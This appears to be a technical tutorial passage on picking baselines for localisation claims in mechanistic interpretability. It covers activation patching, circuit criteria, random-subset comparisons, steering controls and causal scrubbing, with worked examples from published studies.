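# Choosing baselines for localisation claims in mechanistic interpretability

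## What a localisation claim says and how activation patching supports it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers take a network apart, work out what the parts do, and then test their explanation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) compares this process to reverse engineering an engine or a piece of software.

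Much of this work ends in a localisation claim, which is a statement that a small, named set of a network's parts carries a given behaviour. One well-known claim about factual recall is that when a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", blocks in the early-middle layers supply the city while the model processes the last word of the landmark's name. Zhang and Nanda (2023) retested this claim in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* and found a much weaker concentration in those layers when they changed one detail of the experiment.

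A localisation claim is that one part of a network matters and, usually implicitly, that the rest matters much less. It is fairly easy to show that a part matters, but showing that it matters more than other parts one might have named is harder and requires comparing them.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates the vector at every position. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, which *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes as the model's running state for a token.

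Each layer has attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention heads move information to each position from that position and earlier ones. The MLP block works on one position at a time and consists of many small units called neurons. Heads and MLP blocks both add their outputs to the residual stream, and later layers take the sum as their input. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

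An activation is any of the intermediate values in this process. A component is any part we can intervene on, such as a head, an MLP block, a neuron, or a connection between two parts. These may not be the natural units of the computation. Sharkey and colleagues point out that single neurons and single heads often respond to several unrelated things, so a claim about "head 9 in layer 9" may describe only one of that head's functions.

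### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching means replacing a component's activation in one run of the model with its activation from another run and measuring the change in the output. The form that Zhang and Nanda describe uses three runs.

1. The clean run. The model receives "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves the activations of the components under study.
2. The corrupted run. The model receives a closely matched prompt with a different answer, "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher records the output.
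3. The patched run. The model receives the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the value from the clean run. Everything downstream of that component then recomputes from the new value.

If the model is now more likely to output "Paris", the component held some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts. The researcher can repeat the third run for every head or every layer and plot the results.

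The usual measure is the logit difference, which in this example is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". It equals the logarithm of the odds between the two answers, so a difference of 3 makes "Paris" about twenty times as probable as "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust it more than the alternatives. A component that raises the logits of all city names equally leaves it unchanged. It also suits the way a transformer adds up its components' outputs, whereas the same increase of 2 in one logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

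Raw logit differences vary from prompt to prompt, so researchers rescale them:

normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the clean run gives "Paris" a logit of 15 and "Rome" 12, a difference of 3. The corrupted run gives 11 and 14, a difference of −3. With one MLP block patched, the logits are 14 and 12.5, a difference of 1.5. The normalised effect is (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.75. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect on the logit difference, and 1 means it fully restored the clean difference. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) calls this quantity recovery and treats it as an average over a stated population of prompt pairs, since a single pair provides little evidence.

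The choice of corrupted prompt decides what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda give a set of variations on "The Colosseum is in". Swapping in the Louvre traces the parts that handle the landmark. An Italian translation traces the parts that register the language, and a change from "in the city of" to "in the country of" traces whatever picks the attribute to recall. A component that behaves identically on both prompts will score zero however much the model depends on it. (The saved activations can also come from a second model running on the same input, as in the cross-model patching of *Specialist Mediators* (2026).)

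### Restoring an activation and removing one

The procedure above puts a clean activation into a corrupted run. If the behaviour returns, the activation was sufficient to restore it in that context. The reverse procedure puts a corrupted activation into a clean run, and if the behaviour breaks, the activation was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first denoising and the second noising, and they stress that neither result implies the other.

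Their argument uses two small imaginary circuits. In one, component C does its job only if A and B both hold the right information. Restoring A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted, but removing A alone breaks the behaviour. In the other, C needs only A or B, so restoring either one recovers the behaviour, and removing either one has no effect because the other is enough. A researcher who runs only removals will therefore miss components that can substitute for one another, and one who runs only restorations will miss components that must work together. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, prove a general version of this and observe that most automated search methods rely on removal.

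Sufficiency is also weaker evidence of location than it seems. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using two components. An early head copies "Nobel" to the next position, and a later neuron responds to the combination of "Nobel" and "Peace". Restoring the neuron's output is enough to recover "Prize", because that output already reflects what the head did. The head is equally part of the mechanism, but only removing it reveals this.

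Real models also have backup parts. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. In this task, the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three heads, called Name Movers, copy the correct name to the output. Knocking out all three reduced the logit difference by only 5 per cent, because eight other heads took over. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured a loss of 0.28 from an original 2.57 on the same task. Removing the three heads together with their eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. Someone who judged the Name Movers only by removing them would have concluded that they hardly matter.

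Papers on activation patching use the word "sufficient" inconsistently. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) uses it for patching corrupted activations into a clean run, while Heimersheim and Nanda use it for patching clean activations into a corrupted run. It is safer to state which activations were patched into which run.

### Circuits, and three criteria for judging them

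Few behaviours depend on one component. Wang and colleagues therefore describe a model as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. They define a circuit as a part of that graph responsible for some behaviour. Their IOI circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes and includes 1.1 per cent of the model's pairs of a head and a token position.

To test a circuit, Wang and colleagues leave its nodes untouched and replace the activation of every head outside it with that head's average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The average preserves the information that a name belongs in the slot, but not which name. They leave the MLP blocks intact, because the model could no longer do the task when they knocked out all the MLP blocks after the first layer. The claim is therefore that, among the attention heads, these 26 carry out IOI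 while the rest of the model is still running.

This is one of four tests that Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, distinguish.

| Prompt in the run | Activations put in | Where | What a good circuit predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Corrupted | Inside the circuit | The behaviour breaks |
| Corrupted | Clean | Inside the circuit | The behaviour returns |
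| Clean | Corrupted | Everywhere else | The behaviour survives |
| Corrupted | Clean | Everywhere else | The behaviour stays absent |

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria, and most later work on circuits uses them in some form. M is the whole model, C is the circuit, and F is the average logit difference that either achieves on the task.

Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform like the model, so that |F(M) − F(C)| is small. For GPT-2 small, F(M) was 3.56 and the gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the performance. Many later papers use a ratio instead. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) take the score of a model with every component replaced, subtract it from both the circuit's score and the full model's, and divide the first result by the second. A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the model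 with every component replaced, and 1 means that it matches the full model. They also note that researchers use "faithfulness" for two aims. Some want to find the parts that help with the task, while others want to find every part that affects it, including those that hurt.

Completeness requires the circuit to contain everything the model uses. Suppose a model has two identical pathways and needs only one. A circuit containing either pathway alone would be perfectly faithful but would omit half the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore require that, for every subset K of the circuit, the gap between F(C∖K) and F(M∖K), the scores of the circuit and the model after K is removed from each, be small. In the example, removing the named pathway leaves the circuit empty while the model still works through the other pathway, so the gap is large. Checking every subset is infeasible, since 26 heads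 alone have about 67 million. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads produced small gaps. But a greedy search, which built up a subset node by node to maximise the gap, found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference, so even the field's best-studied circuit fails the hardest of these completeness tests. Later papers, including Chen and colleagues', often use a check that takes less compute, removing the whole circuit from the model to see whether the behaviour collapses.

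Minimality requires every node in the circuit to contribute. For each node v, there must be some set K of other nodes such that removing v after K noticeably changes the score. The condition includes K because some nodes are backups, whose contribution shows only when other nodes are missing. Every node in the IOI circuit passed, though for some the change was as little as 1 per cent of the original logit difference.

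### What a high score leaves open

Even a high score, such as a normalised effect of 0.75 or a faithfulness of 87 per cent, means little until we know what else would have scored just as high.

A patch can score well just by damaging the model. In the Eiffel Tower example, suppose a patch destroys the model's ability to tell the two cities apart, so that "Paris" and "Rome" both get a logit of 12. The logit difference is then 0, and the normalised effect is (0 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.5. Half the behaviour seems to have been restored, although the patch carried no information about the Eiffel Tower. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this and suggest looking at the two logits separately, which here shows that most of the gain comes from "Rome" falling from 14 to 12.

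A perfect score can be just as uninformative. If we copy the whole residual stream at the last position after the last layer from the clean run, the patched run must reproduce the clean answer, because the model computes the answer from that vector. The effect is 1 for any pair of prompts with different outputs, even in a network with random weights.

The circuit's size also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda would be more impressed by 80 per cent of the performance from 1 per cent of the components than by 90 per cent from 10 per cent. Some heads make the right answer less likely, and Wang and colleagues found two that do so strongly. A circuit that leaves such heads out can outscore the full model without explaining it better. The score also depends on the test procedure. When Miller and colleagues measured the IOI circuit again under other reasonable-looking settings, some scores came out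 above 100 per cent or below zero.

A low score is no more reliable on its own. Zhang and Nanda patched the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time and counted a head as found if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean. Using the logit difference as the metric, they found only one of the three Name Movers.

Combining tests helps with some of this. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for evidence that restoring the part brings the behaviour back and that removing it destroys the behaviour, along with control patches of unrelated states. Only the control patches show how other parts would have scored.

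### Two meanings of "baseline"

The usual word for such a comparison is "baseline", and in this literature it has a second meaning that causes real confusion.

To give their criteria some scale, Wang and colleagues built a naive circuit from the more obvious heads, without the backups or the heads that push against the answer. Its faithfulness score was 0.1, which they describe as comparable to the full circuit's, so the extra heads did not noticeably improve faithfulness. Random knockouts showed that the naive circuit was much less complete than the full one, but both did about equally badly under the greedy search.

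Elsewhere, "baseline" means whatever replaces a removed part of a network or its input. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026), a study of audio language models, uses the word for the alternative input that supplies activations for everything outside the circuit. *Back to the Baseline* (2025), on image classifiers, uses it for the value that replaces deleted pixels. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) comes close to this usage with "baseline performance", meaning the score of a model with all its heads knocked out. "The result depends on the baseline" can therefore mean either that a rival method did as well or that using zeros as the replacement gave a different result from using averages.

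From here on, "baseline" means only the alternative that a method or localised set is compared with. A "replacement value" is the value put in place of a removed activation, such as zero, a mean, noise or an activation from another prompt.

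## Matching the baseline to the claim

Suppose a researcher finds that ten attention heads preserve most of a model's performance on a task when every other head is fixed at its average output. The researcher could claim that these heads suffice for the task, that the model needs them, that no other heads can do it, or that the search method that found them is better than older ones. Each claim has its own rival explanation, so a comparison that supports one may be irrelevant to another.

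| Claim | Rival explanation | What to compare with |
|---|---|---|
| These parts suffice | Any set of this size suffices | Random sets of the same size and type |
| These parts are needed | Removing any parts does as much harm | Removal of equally many random parts |
| The effect is specific | Any disturbance this large does it | Equally large changes with other content |
| Only these parts | Other sets do as well | A deliberate search for a different set that works |
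| This method finds them better | A cheaper ranking finds them too | The top parts under that ranking |
| Knowing the place is useful | Random places serve as well | The same edit or training at random places |

Papers often make the claim in one row with evidence that only supports another. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, annotated 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that readers could take about half of them as stronger than the evidence. In a typical case, a patching experiment changes the model's output and the paper then calls the patched components "the circuit" for the behaviour. They acknowledge that some of this is only convention in how the field uses verbs such as "encodes". Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, audited ten papers and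 found that five offered a score such as faithfulness as causal support without separately stating the assumptions behind that step. One person coded a hand-picked sample, so we can't infer from the count how common this is. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends reporting which alternative hypotheses a finding rules out and which it leaves open.

The claims in the first two rows need a limit on size, because the whole model is both sufficient and necessary for everything it does. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) therefore treats minimality as independent of sufficiency and necessity. A circuit can be both sufficient and necessary for a behaviour even if half of its parts do nothing.

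Removal experiments need a comparison with removing the same number of components at random. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), switching off 50 "retrieval heads", which fetch information from earlier in the text, cut the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on maths problems in four languages from 24.7 to 4.2 per cent. Switching off 50 random heads cut it to 13.1 per cent. More than half of the damage, 11.6 points out of 20.5, is therefore what we should expect from losing any 50 heads, and only the other 8.9 points are evidence about retrieval heads. On a question-answering test, switching off random heads lowered the score by less than one point, while switching off retrieval heads lowered it by nearly seven, so we have to measure the random baseline separately for each task.

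The hardest claim to support is that only these parts of a model perform the task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for a circuit that performs the IOI task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. They found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each less than 4 per cent of the total, with only 96 connections in common. Each circuit chose the right name on every prompt when all other connections were set to zero. Removing either one from the model reduced accuracy to about 46 per cent, where guessing between the two names would give 50. Each circuit therefore passes tests of both sufficiency and necessity, although it is not the only circuit that can perform the task. The model fails after the first circuit is removed even though 1,193 of the second's connections remain, so failure after removal does not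 show that no alternative exists.

Random sets would not have exposed this, because a random 4 per cent of the connections would very probably fail at the task, making the first circuit look unique. Prompt phrasing also matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that different IOI templates lead to systematically different circuits. The evidence usually supports claiming no more than "a circuit for these prompts".

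For a claim about a method, the natural baseline is a ranking that takes almost no work to produce. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of over 200 papers, lists six families of localising methods. The first, magnitude analysis, ranks model components by the size of quantities such as their activations. Magnitude analysis needs no interventions, so a search that takes thousands of patched runs should find something the ranking misses.

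### Weak and strong baselines

A strong baseline matches the tested set or method in everything except the claimed property. A baseline is weak if it is such a poor alternative that beating it doesn't rule out the main rival explanations.

Strong baselines are preferable because they rule out more alternative explanations. If the chosen heads outperform other heads, some difference between the two sets must be the cause. Ten heads drawn at random from the whole model may differ from the chosen ten in layer, activation size and importance for text of any kind, as well as in their role in the task, and any of these differences could explain the result. Drawing the random heads from the same layers removes one explanation, and matching them on activation size removes another. If the two sets matched on everything except their role in the task, only that role could explain the result.

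Research on steering shows how much this can matter. Steering means adding a direction, which is a vector, to a model's activations in order to shift its behaviour, and the claim is usually that this particular direction carries the behaviour. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, built directions for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, from the average difference between activations on answers that show the behaviour and answers that show its opposite. Raj then tried three controls:

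- a random direction of the same length, which tests whether any push this hard would do;
- a direction from shuffled labels, which tests whether the procedure produces an effect without the behaviour;
- a direction matched on how much it disturbs the model's output elsewhere, which tests whether general disruption is enough.

Across four models, the real directions did substantially better than all three.

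In another experiment the choice of control reversed the conclusion. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, tested whether a model, when explaining its answer, draws on the hint that caused it. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence in which an expert favoured a wrong option. In the most promising model, a direction in the activations predicted the hint with an R² of 0.95. In all three repetitions, edits along it shifted the model's explanation more than edits along a random direction with matched geometry. Eftekharizadeh then fitted a direction by the same procedure but with the hint labels scrambled, so that it could not represent which option the expert had named. Edits along this direction reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. With only the random direction as a control, the experiment would have been reported as a success, even though most of the effect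 had nothing to do with the hint.

Eftekharizadeh's general rule is to match whatever the inference depends on, take out the variable under test, and report anything left unmatched. For a claim about components, this means comparing them with others of the same kind, layer and general importance.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, found that the answer can also differ between models. They steered with function vectors, which average the outputs of heads that a search has picked for a task, and scored each vector against the gain from patching the correct activations through all later layers. In Llama, the vector for English-to-Spanish translation scored 0.82, and four other directions of equal length scored at most 0.09. In Qwen, the vector for turning present tense into past scored 0.54, a random direction scored 0.18,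 and three other structured directions scored between 0.61 and 0.67. Two of these three came from prompts for the same task, so they could be expected to work. The third was the function vector for a different task. It worked at least as well as the original vector, so the effect in Qwen is not specific to the task, although a comparison with the random direction alone would suggest that it is.

### An invented example: ten heads

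In this invented example, a model with 144 attention heads chooses between two answers, so chance accuracy is 0.50. The full model reaches 0.90. A researcher selects ten heads by patching, replaces the activations of all other heads, and repeats the test with three alternative sets. The figures for random heads are averages over many draws.

The share of above-chance accuracy that a set keeps is

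share kept = (accuracy − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50)

| Heads kept | Accuracy | Share kept | What the comparison permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten chosen | 0.84 | 0.85 | |
| Ten random | 0.51 | 0.025 | "These ten suffice, and ten random heads usually do not" |
| Ten with the largest activations | 0.83 | 0.825 | No claim that patching finds better heads |
| Forty random | 0.82 | 0.80 | No claim that only these ten can do the task |

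The conversion matters because raw accuracies make bad sets look better than they are. An accuracy of 0.51 is 61 per cent of 0.84, although guessing would score almost as high.

If the researcher reported only the ten random heads as a baseline, the result would look excellent, with 85 per cent of the performance against 2.5 per cent. That comparison shows that the choice of heads matters, but it is a weak test of the method because almost any sensible ranking would beat random heads. Ranking heads by activation size gives an accuracy within 0.01 of the patching search. With 1,000 test prompts, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.012, so this gap could easily be noise.

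Forty random heads include fewer than three of the chosen ten on average, and the probability that they include all ten is about one in a million, so overlap is unlikely to explain why they do well. Other heads can evidently do the task, only less efficiently. The results therefore support a claim about compactness, that ten well-chosen heads do slightly better than forty random ones. That may be worth publishing, but it is a much weaker claim than "the model does this task with these ten heads". The results also don't show that the model needs the ten heads, since the researcher has not removed them from an otherwise intact model.

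### Causal scrubbing

These comparisons concern which parts matter. A full explanation of a behaviour also states what each part computes. *Causal Scrubbing* (Redwood Research, December 2022) was an early attempt to test such an explanation as a whole. Its premise is that any hypothesis about a mechanism implies that many activations are interchangeable. The test swaps all of these activations and checks whether the model still works.

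Suppose the hypothesis about a model that receives three numbers is that component A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, B does the same for the second, D registers whether either check succeeded, and C is irrelevant. When the model runs on (5, 6, 7), we should be able to replace A's activation with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 both exceed 3. C's activation can come from any input. The algorithm works backwards from the output. At each component, it picks a random input for which the hypothesis assigns that component the same value, takes the activation from there, and repeats this for the components that feed into it. A single run can combine activations from dozens of inputs, but performance should not change if the hypothesis is correct.

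Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that judges whether a string of brackets is balanced. On their scale for this model, 100 per cent was its normal loss and 0 was its loss with shuffled labels. The hypothesis that three heads send the results of particular checks to the output recovered 93 per cent. When the team added claims about how those heads get their information, the figure fell to 72 per cent. They also tested the standard account of induction, a model's ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. That account recovered 35 per cent, which rose to 86 per cent after they added several more pathways.

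As the fall from 93 to 72 shows, a vaguer hypothesis allows fewer swaps and so scores higher. A hypothesis that treats every detail of the model as important allows no swaps and scores 100 per cent. A score therefore needs to be compared with those of equally specific rival hypotheses. Redwood Research described limitations of the test. It cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, and, like a faithfulness score, it can overrate a hypothesis that leaves out components working against the behaviour.

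Few researchers adopted the method. Buck Shlegeris, one of its authors, later wrote that its main contribution was negative results about interpretability, and that these results led the team to leave the field. He suggested that other researchers avoided the method partly because it makes explanations look bad. Another researcher replied that explanations of small models trained on modular arithmetic had held up quite well under the same test.

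### When a baseline is too strong

A reasonable objection to demanding ever stronger baselines is that two sound methods ought to find the same parts, so it would be odd to count their agreement against the finding. In the ten-head example, the ranking by activation size may have done well because it picked nine of the same ten heads, in which case the researcher would be comparing two almost identical sets.

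If a ranking that takes little compute finds the same heads as a compute-intensive search, the search has no demonstrated advantage on this task, and a paper that proposes the search has lost its main result. This doesn't weaken the claim that these heads suffice, and it supports the claim a little because a second procedure found the same heads.

The overlap between the two lists determines which of the two situations applies, so a researcher should report it next to the scores. If the lists shared only one head, each set would still be sufficient for the task, but the researcher could no longer claim that only these heads can do it, as with the two IOI circuits.

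The same problem arises with large random sets. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, point out that a random circuit containing the whole candidate circuit should perform about as well as the candidate. They therefore limit the share of random circuits that the candidate must beat. If 5 per cent of the random circuits contain the candidate, the candidate should have to beat at most 95 per cent.

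However, agreement between methods is limited evidence. The patching search and the activation ranking might agree, for instance, because both favour heads in late layers whatever the task. The claim about the heads therefore still needs its own comparison with random heads from the same layers.

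## Comparing a circuit with random sets of components

A random-subset baseline puts random sets of components through the same experiment as the circuit, to find out whether any set of that size would have scored as well.

### Drawing the sets and computing a p-value

Suppose a circuit in GPT-2 small has three attention heads, two in layer 3 and one in layer 7. The loosest baseline takes any three components, which would often mean comparing heads with MLP blocks. A better baseline takes any three heads. The best of the three takes two heads from layer 3 and one from layer 7, and if the circuit uses a head only at the last token, its random counterpart also acts only there. Matching this closely still leaves 792 possible sets, which is plenty for a random baseline.

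When a circuit is a set of connections, the random sets it is compared with need to contain a route from the input to the output. Connections picked one at a time rarely form such a route, and a set without one can't do any task. Shi and colleagues avoid this problem by building each random circuit from random walks that start at the input and end at the output.

Every random set then goes through the same test as the circuit, with the same metric and replacement values. The prompts should be ones that the search for the circuit never used. The search picked the circuit for its score on the old prompts, so part of that score may be luck, and the random sets had no such selection in their favour. The p-value is

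p = (1 + draws at least as good) / (1 + draws)

If 3 of 99 random sets match or beat the circuit, p is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.04. If the circuit were just another random draw, it would be equally likely to take any rank among the 100 sets, so it would have a 4 per cent chance of ranking in the top 4. The 1 added to the numerator counts the circuit itself and keeps p above zero. In removal experiments, the count is of random sets whose removal does at least as much damage as removing the circuit.

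The number of draws limits how small p can get. With ten draws, p cannot be lower than 1/11, or about 0.09, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19. A small p also doesn't measure how much better the circuit is or show whether the random sets were a good baseline, so their scores belong in the report too.

### The entity-tracking circuit in Llama-7B

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studies entity tracking, the ability to remember what a text has said about each of several things. The prompts place seven objects in seven lettered boxes ("The apple is in Box F" and so on) and end with "Box F contains the". The model should answer "apple". Guessing at random among the seven objects would be right 14 per cent of the time.

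They searched Llama-7B for the responsible heads with path patching, which changes only what one component sends to another. The replacement activations came from prompts with random boxes and objects, and the score was the resulting fall in the probability of the right object. They began with the heads that most affect the output directly, then looked for the heads that feed those, and so on backwards. This gave 90 heads in four groups, each group acting at a particular token. After they dropped heads that contributed less than 1 per cent to the circuit's performance, 72 remained. (A head that acts at two tokens counts twice. The whole model has 1,024 heads.)

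To test the circuit, they replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average output and left all the MLP blocks running. They ran the same test on ten random circuits with the same number of heads as the original, both in total and at each token position. They also tested the same circuit in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B. The table gives the accuracy of each.

| Model | Further training | Full model | 72-head circuit | Random circuits |
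|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.01 |

Prakash and colleagues concluded that the fine-tuned models still track entities mainly with the original circuit, although Goat-7B and FLoat-7B need additional heads to reach their full accuracy. (They then patched activations between models to find out what fine-tuning had improved.)

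### Why this baseline is weak

The gap between 0.66 and 0.00 is less decisive than it looks, because the random circuits did far worse than guessing. A model that couldn't track which object was in which box, but still named one of the seven, would score about 0.14. Fixing nearly every head at its average had therefore broken something much more basic than entity tracking.

A set of heads that copied any one of the seven objects to the output would outperform a broken model without tracking anything. The comparison with random circuits rules out the idea that any 72 heads suffice, but it can't show that these 72 are special among the sets that leave the model working. The better evidence for the circuit is that its score of 0.66 is far above the 0.14 expected from picking one of the seven objects at random, which doesn't depend on the random circuits.

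Drawing more random circuits would not help much. With ten, the p-value is 0.09. Ten thousand that all scored 0.00 would lower it to 0.0001, but we would still only know that broken models fail at the task. Somewhat larger random circuits don't help either. Prakash and colleagues searched Goat-7B separately and found a circuit of 175 heads, and random circuits matched to it scored at most 0.02 in any of the four models.

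The same problem appears in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which describes circuits that distinguish living from non-living things in four models. At the point where each circuit first reaches 85 per cent faithfulness, it scores 85.6 to 93.5 percentage points higher than random sets of connections. The random sets restored no meaningful performance, so these gaps mostly repeat the circuits' own scores.

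Several changes would make the entity-tracking baseline stronger:

- Match the layers too. The 40 heads that act most directly on the answer all lie in layers 14 to 29, while the 20 at the queried box's label lie in layers 1 to 13. Random circuits matched only on position will put many heads in the wrong part of the model.
- Keep most of the circuit and swap the rest for random heads from the same layers and positions. The model then has a chance of working, and the result is about the swapped heads.
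- Score the model's choice among the seven objects instead of among all the words it knows, so that a set with partial information gets some credit.

The paper's figures provide a more useful random comparison for the claim that fine-tuning preserved the circuit. Of the 72 heads in the Llama-7B circuit, 54 also appear in the same group in the Goat-7B circuit. If the heads in each group were chosen at random, we would expect an overlap of about 4, or roughly twice that if we confined both sets to similar layers. This comparison doesn't involve a broken model, and it supports the claim better than the zeros in the table do.

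### Larger random circuits and stricter tests

Shi and colleagues made the difficulty of the baseline something a researcher can adjust. They examined six circuits. Two came from Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so that the true circuit is known in advance. Other researchers had found the remaining four in trained models:

- the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small;
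- a greater-than circuit, also in GPT-2 small, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year;
- an induction circuit in a two-layer model;
- a docstring circuit in a four-layer model, which predicts the next argument name in a function's documentation.

Three of Shi and colleagues' tests are strict and compare the circuit with an ideal. The equivalence test requires the circuit and the full model to outscore each other about equally often. The independence test removes the circuit and requires the remaining model's scores to be statistically independent of the full model's. The minimality test looks for useless connections in the circuit, and it needs its own random baseline because the effect of removing a useless connection is unknown. They therefore added a random path to the circuit, assumed it was useless, and measured the effect of removing one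 of the path's connections. Removing any of the circuit's original connections should have a larger effect.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The docstring circuit's pass is doubtful because the paper's appendix lists it as a failure and reports that fewer than half of its connections stand out from the random ones. The circuits that failed the equivalence test did so by wide margins. The IOI circuit outscored the full model on 24 per cent of prompts, and the other three on 10 per cent or fewer. Removing about half of the greater-than circuit's connections, or about a fifth of the IOI circuit's, also had little effect on faithfulness.

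The sufficiency test is more lenient. It compares the circuit with 100 random circuits to test whether the circuit is more faithful than at least 90 per cent of all such circuits. To establish this at the usual 5 per cent level, the circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100. The p-value formula above gives the same threshold, since the p-value is 5/101, or just under 0.05, when four random circuits are at least as faithful.

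The researcher can then make the random circuits larger. The docstring and induction circuits still beat random circuits containing 30 per cent of the model's connections, and the IOI and greater-than circuits beat random circuits containing 90 per cent. This is much more informative than comparing circuits of equal size, because the only disadvantage of a random circuit with 90 per cent of the connections is that it may lack some that matter.

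Larger random circuits also allow a finer check. If a circuit is the only part of the model that does the task, a random circuit should do as well only when it contains that whole circuit, so the share of random circuits that do as well should equal the share that contain it. Shi and colleagues found that the induction circuit came closer to this than the docstring circuit, although the two had looked alike in the earlier comparison with random circuits.

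The IOI circuit outperformed random circuits many times its size, so it is very different from a random part of the model. However, it failed all three strict tests, so it is far from a complete and economical account of the task.

### Removing random parts

Random sets are often more informative in removal experiments, because the model still works after losing a few parts. Prakash and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens in Llama-7B. Accuracy depended on access to two of them, the label of the queried box and the correct object. Blocking a random earlier token did not reduce accuracy, so the effect was specific to the chosen tokens.

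The result of this comparison can depend on where the random components are drawn from. Shi and colleagues removed each of the four circuits found in trained models and compared the damage with that from removing random circuits of equal size. Removing each of the four did significantly more damage when they drew the random circuits only from connections outside the circuit under test, but the difference was no longer significant for the docstring circuit when they drew from the whole model.

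Shi and colleagues suggest that random circuits drawn from the whole model may include some of the circuit's own connections, and if every one of those is essential, removing a few does as much harm as removing them all. If so, the docstring result is weak evidence against the circuit. But it shows that a claim that removing a circuit does more damage than removing random parts is incomplete unless we know which parts were eligible. Removing the IOI or greater-than circuit did more damage than removing the whole model, but only with some replacement values. Shi and colleagues concluded that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

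In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) grouped heads that tend to focus on the same inputs, then removed each group and compared the damage with that from removing five random sets of heads. With only five random sets, the p-value cannot fall below 1/6, or about 0.17, so Xu reported how many standard deviations separated the group from the random sets.

The distance in standard deviations between a circuit's effect and the average effect of random sets can mislead, because it depends on how much the random sets vary as well as on the size of the effect. In OLMo 1B, a language model, removing a group of ten heads raised the loss (the model's average prediction error) on ordinary text by 1.44. Removing random sets lowered it by 0.12 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.04, which puts the group 36 standard deviations away. On artificial repeated sequences,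 removing a different group of five heads raised the loss by 1.85, but the random sets varied much more, so the distance was only 1.8 standard deviations. Xu points out that the larger effect had the far smaller distance, and warns against reading the 36 as a sign of the strongest effect.

The two baselines also differed in strength. The five heads all lie in the first layer, and Xu drew their random sets from that layer. The ten heads lie in the first two layers, but Xu's general procedure draws random sets from anywhere in the model outside the group, so some of that gap may reflect how much early layers matter for any text. The intact model also got only 1 per cent of the artificial sequences right, which leaves very little behaviour to localise.

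A large difference from random sets can be in the wrong direction. In OLMoE, a related model that sends each token through a few of its many "expert" blocks, removing a group of 22 heads lowered the loss, a change 5.6 standard deviations larger than that from removing random heads. The model predicted better without these heads, so Xu rejected the group as a circuit. Since every random set did more damage than the group, the p-value for damage would be 6/6, or 1.

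### Six heads in a jet classifier

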